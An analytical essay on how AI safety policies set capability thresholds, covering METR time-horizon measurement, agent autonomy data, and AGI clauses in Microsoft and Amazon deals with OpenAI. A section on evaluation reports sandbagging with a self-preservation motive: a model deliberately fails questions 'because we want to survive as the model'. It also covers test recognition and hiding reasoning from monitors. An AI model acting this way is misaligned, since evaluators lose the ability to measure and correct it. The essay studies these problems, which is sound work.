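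OpenAI's other sign of Critical, the superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning. The post dismisses it because an agent better at AI research than the best people would come very late in the process. The arithmetic of shared work supports this objection, since research can speed up greatly while people still do part of it better than the AI.

OpenAI's choice has some merit because a test over several months filters out false alarms. A single model may arrive early only because the company changed its release schedule or bought more chips. False alarms matter more at OpenAI because crossing the threshold halts development. Anthropic's doubling threshold leads to more logging, security work and outside review, with no automatic pause, so it can reasonably take effect on weaker evidence. Comparing "two" with "five" without also comparing what each threshold requires makes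 OpenAI look more careless than it is.

OpenAI also intends High to be the earlier warning. It says that by the time a model reaches High, OpenAI needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. But the only specific safeguard it lists for High self-improvement is stronger security. Research could then go two, three or four times faster without any new duty under this part of the framework. An intermediate level, set at about double the pace and requiring close monitoring of the research and outside review, would fill the gap without forcing OpenAI to halt on weak evidence. Anthropic similarly says of its own policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.

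The complaint about measurement is harder to answer. The post points out that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, say how to compare releases or specify how many months "several" is. Estimates are imprecise even for algorithms used in the initial stage of training, where the data are best. The research group Epoch AI gives a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for their rate of improvement. The slow end of that range is about three times as long as the fast end, so a real acceleration could be hard to distinguish from error. Many recent gains come from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

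Anthropic's doubling threshold has much the same problem, and it also requires a comparison with progress made without significant help from AI. Anthropic cannot observe that progress directly once its researchers rely heavily on Claude, so it has to use old data or estimate what they would have achieved alone. The threshold partly compensates for this by requiring only that automation be a "plausible" cause of the increase.

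The author would replace the speed test with a measure of independent work. Development would halt once a model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. The author concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive, but cares more about having a concrete commitment that an independent body would judge. When a commenter argued for stopping immediately, the author agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future threshold would be easier to get accepted.

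Such a test could trigger the threshold before a company had put the model to work, which a measurement of past speed cannot do. But a company might already be making very fast research progress with models that fail the test, if people supplied the judgement that kept long projects on course. The test would therefore work better as an additional trigger than as a replacement for the speed test.

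The post also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and conclude that it was not meaningfully increasing the overall risk. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The exception would be especially awkward for self-improvement, because OpenAI would face the most pressure to relax a halt when a rival was also accelerating.

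## Can unsupervised operation be measured well enough to trigger a duty?

The proposal to halt development once a model can do two months of work alone depends on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete alone at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model would typically finish a two-month task in much less than two months.

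### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark as passed or failed. They range from a second's work to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses expert estimates.

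Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is how long the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble many others in the suite.

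A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are also better specified than most jobs, with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

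### How accurate are the figures?

The error ranges widen as the horizons approach the length of METR's longest tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

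The first three rows come from January 2026. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. The range for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite is nearly saturated. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

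The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates the horizon for Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, which lowers it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a few research engineering tasks at which the model seems unusually good.

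This also makes the number easier to game. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that an earlier version of the suite had few tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer could train on such contests to get a longer horizon, or leave that training out if a long horizon triggered a burdensome duty.

Human working times add more error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

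The growth rate is more robust, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change how fast the horizon doubles. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The choice of period matters more. METR's figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (with a range of 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024.

The difficulty of a tenfold increase in an AI model's time horizon depends on where the increase starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A company that saw the first increase might expect the second to come as quickly, and be wrong about how long it had to prepare.

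METR returned to the shortage of hard tasks in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A single time horizon can't represent both the continued exponential progress on some abilities and the models' failure, when asked, to design any new AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful.

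### Which success rate should a clause use?

The formula can be rearranged to give the horizon at any success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon is about 1/207 of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have a 99% horizon of less than five minutes. METR's published figures for GPT-5 give a slightly worse ratio of about 1 to 5.5, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The table applies GPT-5's slope to a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

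| Required success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 237 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| 95% | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 3.4 minutes |

The top and bottom rows are calculated from the formula, not measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The curve also fits easy tasks badly, since models occasionally fail ones that should be trivial.

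Those odd failures distort the 50% figure too. METR recalculated the horizons for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Without the early failures, the best-fitting curve stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, so it crosses 50% sooner. A developer could therefore make its model more reliable and end up further below a threshold set at 50%. METR found that using one slope for all models best predicted results on unseen tasks, and a clause could require that method.

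The success rate that should trigger a duty depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker who can tell whether a break-in worked can try again, so even a 10% chance may be enough. But retries help less than they would if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. If a model always succeeds at a third of tasks, never succeeds at another third and has an even chance on the rest, five attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to only about 66%. Retrying is also harder for an attacker when each attempt uses up scarce materials or alerts the defenders.

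An employer often can't retry, because the agent has already sent the payment or deleted the file. A clause about replacing workers should therefore require a success rate of about 95% or 99%, unless the work is easy to check. AI research is closer to the attacker's case, since a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power.

Loss of control could justify either a high or a low success-rate threshold. A single model that must escape notice may get only one chance, so it would need to be very reliable. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and in a group that large each agent can fail most of the time. A low threshold is safer for this risk, though it will produce more false alarms.

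### When would a two-month clause take effect?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a halt when METR's 50% horizon reaches two months, but doesn't say how many hours that is. Two months of full-time work is about 347 hours. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a reasonable starting point because its 12-hour horizon is below METR's 16-hour limit. Getting from 12 hours to 347 takes about 4.9 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the halt would come 636 days later, in November 2027.

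Each row below changes one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Date of the halt |
|---|---|
| 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 131 days | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 89 days | April 2027 |
| Doubling every 196 days | September 2028 |
| Opus 4.6 at the top of its range (66 hours) | December 2026 |
| Opus 4.6 at the bottom of its range (5.3 hours) | April 2028 |
| 80% success instead of 50%, with GPT-5's slope | September 2028 |
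| Two months of calendar time (1,460 hours) | July 2028 |

The error in Opus 4.6's horizon alone spreads the trigger date over 16 months. In general, an error by a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, or about four months. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves it by about five months in either direction. Because the horizon is growing so quickly, uncertainty about it affects the date less than it seems to. But four months is still a long time to halt a company or let it continue by mistake.

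The last row shows that a careless definition can matter as much as a statistical error. The post expected "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare", using a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, going from 12 hours to two months takes almost exactly two years if the two months are calendar time, but only about 17 months if they are working time. METR measures working time, so by its own method the post may have been too optimistic about how long was left to prepare.

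Measuring when models cross the threshold is harder than projecting it. On the 131-day trend, the best models would have a horizon of about 60 hours by early December 2026. Cotra guessed in March that it would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The threshold is more than ten times as long as any task in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, none of which takes over 30 hours. Timing three people on each of 50 two-month tasks would take 25 years of skilled work. METR would presumably have to estimate the times instead, which is less accurate.

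METR also doesn't promise to measure every model. It had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 by its May update. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. A developer could cross the threshold with an unreleased model that METR had never tested.

A cautious clause could take effect when the top of the error range crosses the threshold. That would bring the halt forward by about eleven months if the range stayed as wide as it is for Opus 4.6. Unlike a clause based on the central estimate, it would also give the developer a reason to pay for better tests, because adding long tasks usually narrows the range. When METR doubled its number of long tasks, the top of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

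Time horizons are better suited to triggering lighter duties at lower thresholds. If a model's measured horizon passes eight hours, the company could monitor it more closely and commission harder tests, and little would be lost if the true figure were five. Halting all development at 347 hours requires a far more precise measurement, and METR has the least data on tasks that long.

### Do the horizons hold in real work?

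Data from inside AI companies suggests much shorter horizons than the benchmark does. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* examined how the company's researchers use agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

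Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with METR-style horizons inferred from models' scores on other benchmarks. The inferred 80% horizon for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours. Naam puts the figure from OpenAI's own work at about 12 minutes, 133 times lower, and the figure from Google's at about nine minutes, 177 times lower. The gaps shrink to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google when Naam matches each company's data to the models it actually used.

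The two kinds of evidence lead to very different dates for the two-month clause. Assuming GPT-5's slope, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 146 hours, which would reach the required 347 hours in February 2027. OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon in real work was probably under three hours, about seven doublings short of 347. If each doubling took 131 days, the clause would take effect in 2029, but Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than that.

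Part of the gap is probably real. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Some of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of tasks. Naam acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. These count against an agent even though a person would have failed too, whereas METR's tasks are at least meant to be solvable.

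A company's own AI research tasks are closer to the danger than a benchmark is. But the company decides which tasks count and what qualifies as help, and outsiders may not see the evidence. METR studied Anthropic in November 2026 and reported that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, the level named in Anthropic's threshold. Newsroom America describes the published study as heavily redacted, and Naam blames Anthropic for withholding the most compelling evidence.

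Agents can complete longer tasks when humans direct them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Without help, OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. A clause based on assisted work could therefore take effect well before one based on independent work.

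### How much independence do people give agents?

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how much autonomy AI agents exercised in actual use. It examined whole sessions in Claude Code and, for other products, 998,481 individual actions by agents using Claude. Claude judged how risky and how independent each action was, because privacy rules stopped the researchers from reading most of the data.

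Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its runs compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. A clause could therefore rate experienced users as less careful than new users if it counted approvals, or more careful if it counted interruptions.

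Averages can also change when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose new users approve everything automatically in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, and neither rate changes. If experienced users' share of sessions grows from a quarter to three-quarters, the overall rate rises from 25% to 35%. A changing mix of users may also have shortened runs. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users had doubled. Faster models shorten runs as well, even if they do the same work with no more supervision.

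Across the wider sample of actions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic found that Claude tended to detect human involvement where there was none, so the true figure for human involvement is probably lower than 73%. But a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

Later data covers more use but doesn't show how much of it is independent. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. OpenAI's research division runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human working day. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as agents doing three days' work for every one by a researcher. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent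 workdays for every human research day*, points out that the figure counts running time, not results. It doesn't measure independence either, since a researcher who ran three agents all day and corrected each one every ten minutes would produce almost the same number.

A clause based on ability can take effect while a model is still inside the company, but one based on use has to wait until people trust the model with longer jobs. That may be months after release, which is too late for a danger that arises during training. Anthropic calls the gap between ability and use a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than people give them.

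A clause based on use can take effect before one based on ability if people stop supervising a mediocre agent because it is cheap and convenient. Use also reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that behaved badly in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access. Ability is therefore the better basis for duties before release, and evidence from use is a good reason to tighten them afterwards.

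Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action and would ask instead whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in. This ability is closer to what matters for safety, but it is much harder to measure.

### How can a test understate what a model can do?

A model's score depends on the software that gives it tools and manages its work. When METR moved to a new testing system and ran the same tasks on both, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes were within the error ranges, but they still show that a developer could choose whichever system gave the more convenient result unless the clause named one.

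Restrictions on how a model works can matter far more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on different tasks from METR's, without letting it write out its reasoning, and estimated that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. When OpenAI tested the same model with extended reasoning, it worked on a browser exploit for 29 hours and succeeded. The testing budget has a similar effect. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, so an outside tester with a small budget may see much less capability than a developer or a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

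Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's *Notes* report that Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a temptation looked planted. Such a model could behave well on alignment tests or hold back on capability tests.

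*OpenAI releases anti scheming research results for AI models* provides direct evidence of the second problem. It describes an experiment in which a model deliberately answered only four out of ten questions correctly to stay below a 50% limit. The model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to fail on purpose "because we want to survive as the model". A published threshold gives such a model an exact score to stay under.

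The model's written reasoning in that experiment revealed what it was doing, but evaluators can't count on that. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could underperform undetected when instructed to. That doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, but OpenAI concludes that it is important to develop ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

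Even slight underperformance could delay a trigger based on time horizon. Suppose a model can complete 16% of a set of very long tasks but holds back and completes only 10%. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, that is equivalent to nearly halving its time horizon, which would delay the trigger by about four months.

All of these problems can make a model look weaker than it is, whereas contamination and guessing the marking scheme can make it look stronger. A clause can therefore treat high and low scores differently. A high score that survives checks for cheating would trigger the duty. A low score would exempt the developer only if it had tested the model with generous budgets and several sets of tools, and had tried to train out any underperformance. This would cost more than running a benchmark once, and it still might not expose a model that was good at hiding its ability.

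## What happened to contracts that depended on AGI or on profit?

The two sides of a commercial contract often want opposite answers about whether an AI system has reached a milestone. For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies reworded this clause several times and removed it in April 2026, before OpenAI ever invoked it.

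### How the clause changed

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording from July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so the two companies needed a definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

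OpenAI wrote the Charter to explain its mission, and its definition of AGI serves that purpose well enough. But the definition is a poor contract term because it doesn't quantify the autonomy, skill or economic value it requires. Even "most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. Computer work tends to pay well, so a system that could do only computer work would reach "most" sooner by wages than by hours.

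The next known version defined AGI by profit. In December 2024, a press report quoted by Willison described an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" enough profit to pay Microsoft and the other early investors their maximum return. That total was about $100 billion, according to OpenAI's documents.

The profit test makes more sense as a payment term than as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, and the test let Microsoft keep its rights until the technology was good enough to pay those investors in full. But the words "ability to generate" are easy to dispute. Although an accountant can check whether a company has earned $100 billion, deciding whether its systems could earn that much requires a forecast of prices, costs and competitors, and each company would have had reason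 to commission a different forecast.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until AGI. It also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The agreement extended Microsoft's licence to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Under these terms, a verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and a stream of its revenue, but Microsoft could have kept selling products based on OpenAI's models.

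Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the definition that the panel would apply. In February 2026 they announced that the contract's definition and process were unchanged, again without printing the definition. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a reprinted Financial Times article, gives the Charter's wording. So it is unclear whether the profit test still applied at the end, or whether the panel would have had to rule on the Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" with no other guidance.

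The clause ended on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The cap is also a milestone based on money, but it is much simpler than the $100 billion test because both companies can add up what OpenAI has already paid.

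### Why both sides preferred fixed dates

A person familiar with Microsoft's position said in an article The Irish Times carried, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Microsoft gets 20% of what OpenAI earns from its products, even when OpenAI sells them through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI 20% of what it makes from selling access to ChatGPT on its own servers, or worry that OpenAI will declare AGI.

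OpenAI became free to sell through any cloud provider, although its products will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That mattered because Microsoft was considering legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion deal with Amazon. The cap limits what OpenAI will pay Microsoft. OpenAI also began winding down the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. With a stock-market listing in view, OpenAI could show investors simpler obligations.

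OpenAI's agreement is still a little odd, because a company that expects to build AGI soon should value a clause that ends its payments when it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI owes Microsoft $10 billion a year for five years, and that the payments stop for good once the panel verifies AGI. If Microsoft thinks the chance of verification is 5% a year, it expects to receive about $43 billion. If OpenAI thinks the chance is 20% a year, it expects to pay only about $27 billion. OpenAI would then offer no more than $27 billion to settle, and Microsoft would want at least $43 billion.

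The companies could bridge a gap like that because they had other things to trade, above all OpenAI's access to other clouds. Whatever OpenAI thought of its own models, it may also have doubted that the panel would quickly agree. A ruling worth tens of billions of dollars would probably have ended up in court, and anyone buying OpenAI shares in the meantime would have had to guess the result.

This doesn't mean that safety policies should also replace capability thresholds with dates. Microsoft and OpenAI were dividing money, and they could use dates to do that without losing much. But nobody can fix in advance the date when a model will become able to help someone build a weapon. The parties to a contract can also compensate each other for giving up a clause, while the public, which a safety clause is meant to protect, usually isn't part of the negotiation.

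### Would GPT-6 Astra have counted as AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the clause ended. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a more cautious remark, that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

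Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Brockman replied that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI lost nothing by using it. That seems right about the incentives. A year earlier, the same remark from OpenAI's president could have alarmed Microsoft's lawyers. By September it had no legal effect, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have been willing to argue before a panel.

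The earlier versions of the clause would have treated Astra differently.

| Version | Who would have decided | Would Astra have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: licence for "pre-AGI" technology, using the Charter's definition | Apparently OpenAI | Probably not, though OpenAI could have made a case |
| 2023: ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not public | No if OpenAI must already have earned it; arguable if a forecast is enough |
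| October 2025: declaration by OpenAI, verified by experts | OpenAI, then the panel | Not without a formal declaration; after one, it would depend on who sat on the panel |
| April 2026: fixed dates and a payment cap | Nobody needs to | Makes no difference |

Under the Charter's definition, OpenAI could have pointed to Astra's 29 hours of work on a browser exploit as evidence of high autonomy. Axios also lists professional tasks that OpenAI says the model can do in ordinary software, such as laying out a circuit board and filling in a draft tax return. Microsoft could have answered that OpenAI's own safety rating placed Astra's help with AI research below that of a very capable mid-career engineer. It could also have pointed out that much economically valuable work is physical, such as nursing, building and cooking, which a model that operates a computer does not do.

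Forlini paraphrases OpenAI's old definition as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work as well as people or better. Replacing the original "most" with "all" makes the test far stricter, and Astra would plainly fail it, while replacing "outperform" with "as well as" makes it easier. These changes wouldn't mislead many readers of a business article, but either could decide a contract dispute.

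The profit test depends on the meaning of "ability". OpenAI was still losing money in August 2026, according to Zhang (张) in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. But investors had valued the company at $852 billion and presumably expected it to earn well over $100 billion eventually. OpenAI could have cited that valuation as evidence that its systems had the ability to generate the money. Microsoft would have replied that investors were paying for models OpenAI had yet to build. Both arguments are reasonable, which suggests that the test did not make AGI as concrete as it was supposed to.

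The panel might not have settled the matter either. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted on 6 September that AGI had arrived, and the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang would hardly have qualified as independent, because Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI that year. Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which scores systems on skill alone, but Forrester complains that he then turned to ten requirements from a bet, some of which sound more like superintelligence. If experts can't agree on what to measure, the verdict depends largely on who is on the panel.

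### Amazon's secret milestone

OpenAI made another deal with a milestone while the Microsoft clause was still in force. On 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it by the end of March. Amazon said the other $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met".

The filings show how the second payment worked but don't define its main condition. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) says Amazon must buy the remaining shares once OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares in the United States, whichever happens first. The agreement itself, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls meeting the milestones a "Mandatory Funding Event" but blacks out the definition. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy the remaining shares. Any dispute would go to a court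 in Delaware. The obligation was due to expire at the end of 2028.

Press reports suggested a meaning for the missing words. The Information, citing three people involved, reported during the negotiations that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. After the deal closed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) also described the alternative to a listing as a technological milestone. These reports may well be right about what the negotiators discussed, but they don't establish the final wording, and a milestone called AGI could have been defined quite differently than in the Charter.

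Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire, a technology news site, took this as a signal that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But taken literally, Altman ruled out only new deals that stop at AGI, as Microsoft's rights did. The reported Amazon clause would instead have triggered a payment at AGI, so his answer doesn't establish whether the reports were right.

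Amazon has since paid in full. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports, from Amazon's filing of 31 July, that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion some time after June. OpenAI had not gone public, but Amazon didn't say why it had paid, so the payment doesn't prove that OpenAI had secretly met the milestone.

Under the terms of the agreement, however, Amazon's purchase looks much more like a voluntary one. Amazon could choose to buy any or all of the shares at any time before a listing. A Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged it to buy all the remaining shares at once, unless the law allowed it to buy only some of them. Amazon instead bought about two-fifths of the shares in the second quarter and the rest later. Zhang also cites the Financial Times' report that neither condition had been met, and that Amazon agreed to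 pay the full amount after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April.

The milestone probably never took effect, and it no longer can, because Amazon's obligation ended when it bought the last shares. The milestone only set a deadline for Amazon to pay, and Amazon chose to pay sooner. Amazon bought the last shares before OpenAI released Astra, so nobody had to argue about whether Astra met a secret definition.

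### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

The Charter contains another milestone clause, which no investor negotiated. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

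The idea behind the promise is sound, because two companies racing to finish first both have reason to cut back on safety work, and the promise takes one of them out of the race. Unlike the Microsoft clause, it also takes effect before AGI exists. A 30% chance of success in each of the next two years would be just enough to trigger the promise, since the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

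But a forecast is even harder to verify than an achievement, and OpenAI both makes the forecast and decides whether the rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve help. A rival could hardly sue to enforce a promise in a mission statement, and OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the promise has lapsed, because no other project can now get there first. If he is wrong but AGI is close, OpenAI would have to say whether any competitor has a better-than-even chance, and it has strong commercial reasons not to raise the question.

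### Why profit is a poor sign of danger

Profit is easier to use in a contract clause than AGI because companies already measure it, auditors check it, and courts are used to disputes about it. But profit depends on many things besides what an AI system can do.

The table uses invented figures to show the same model in three markets. In the first two, customers get $500 billion worth of work from the model each year, which costs the developer $100 billion to provide. In the third, customers have been slow to adopt the model and use it a tenth as much.

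| Market | Price | Revenue a year | Profit a year | Time to earn $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious competitor | Half of what the work is worth | $250 billion | $150 billion | 8 months |
| Several equally good models | Running cost plus 10% | $110 billion | $10 billion | 10 years |
| No competitor, slow adoption | Half of what the work is worth | $25 billion | $15 billion | 6 years 8 months |

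The model's abilities are the same in every row. Competition delays the trigger by more than nine years, even though customers get as much work done as in the first market and pay less for it. OpenAI cut the prices of two of its models on 30 July 2026, according to PYMNTS. Such a cut can bring a capable model to more people while delaying a profit milestone.

The developer also has some control over when it crosses the profit threshold. If it spends all its income on the next training run, it may report no profit for years. This needn't be deceptive, since a fast-growing company would want to reinvest anyway. But a developer could also delay becoming profitable if it would lose something by crossing the threshold, or cut its research budget for a year to cross it sooner if it would gain.

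For safety, the worst problem with a profit threshold is delay, since a model earns nothing from customers while its developer keeps it in-house. OpenAI, for example, held Astra back and then limited its most advanced hacking functions to approved users. Such precautions reduce sales, so the threshold would tend to take effect later for a model its developer considered dangerous than for a similar one it considered harmless.

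Profit can also trigger a clause when nothing dangerous has happened. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A company could make that much by selling subscriptions and advertisements for a chatbot that can't replace a researcher or break into a computer.

### Can tests of paid work do better?

A clause could instead depend on how much paid work a model can do, whether or not anyone pays for it. Price and competition would not affect the result, and a company could run the test before release. Two benchmarks from late 2025 try to measure this in different ways.

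OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 did so in 83%.

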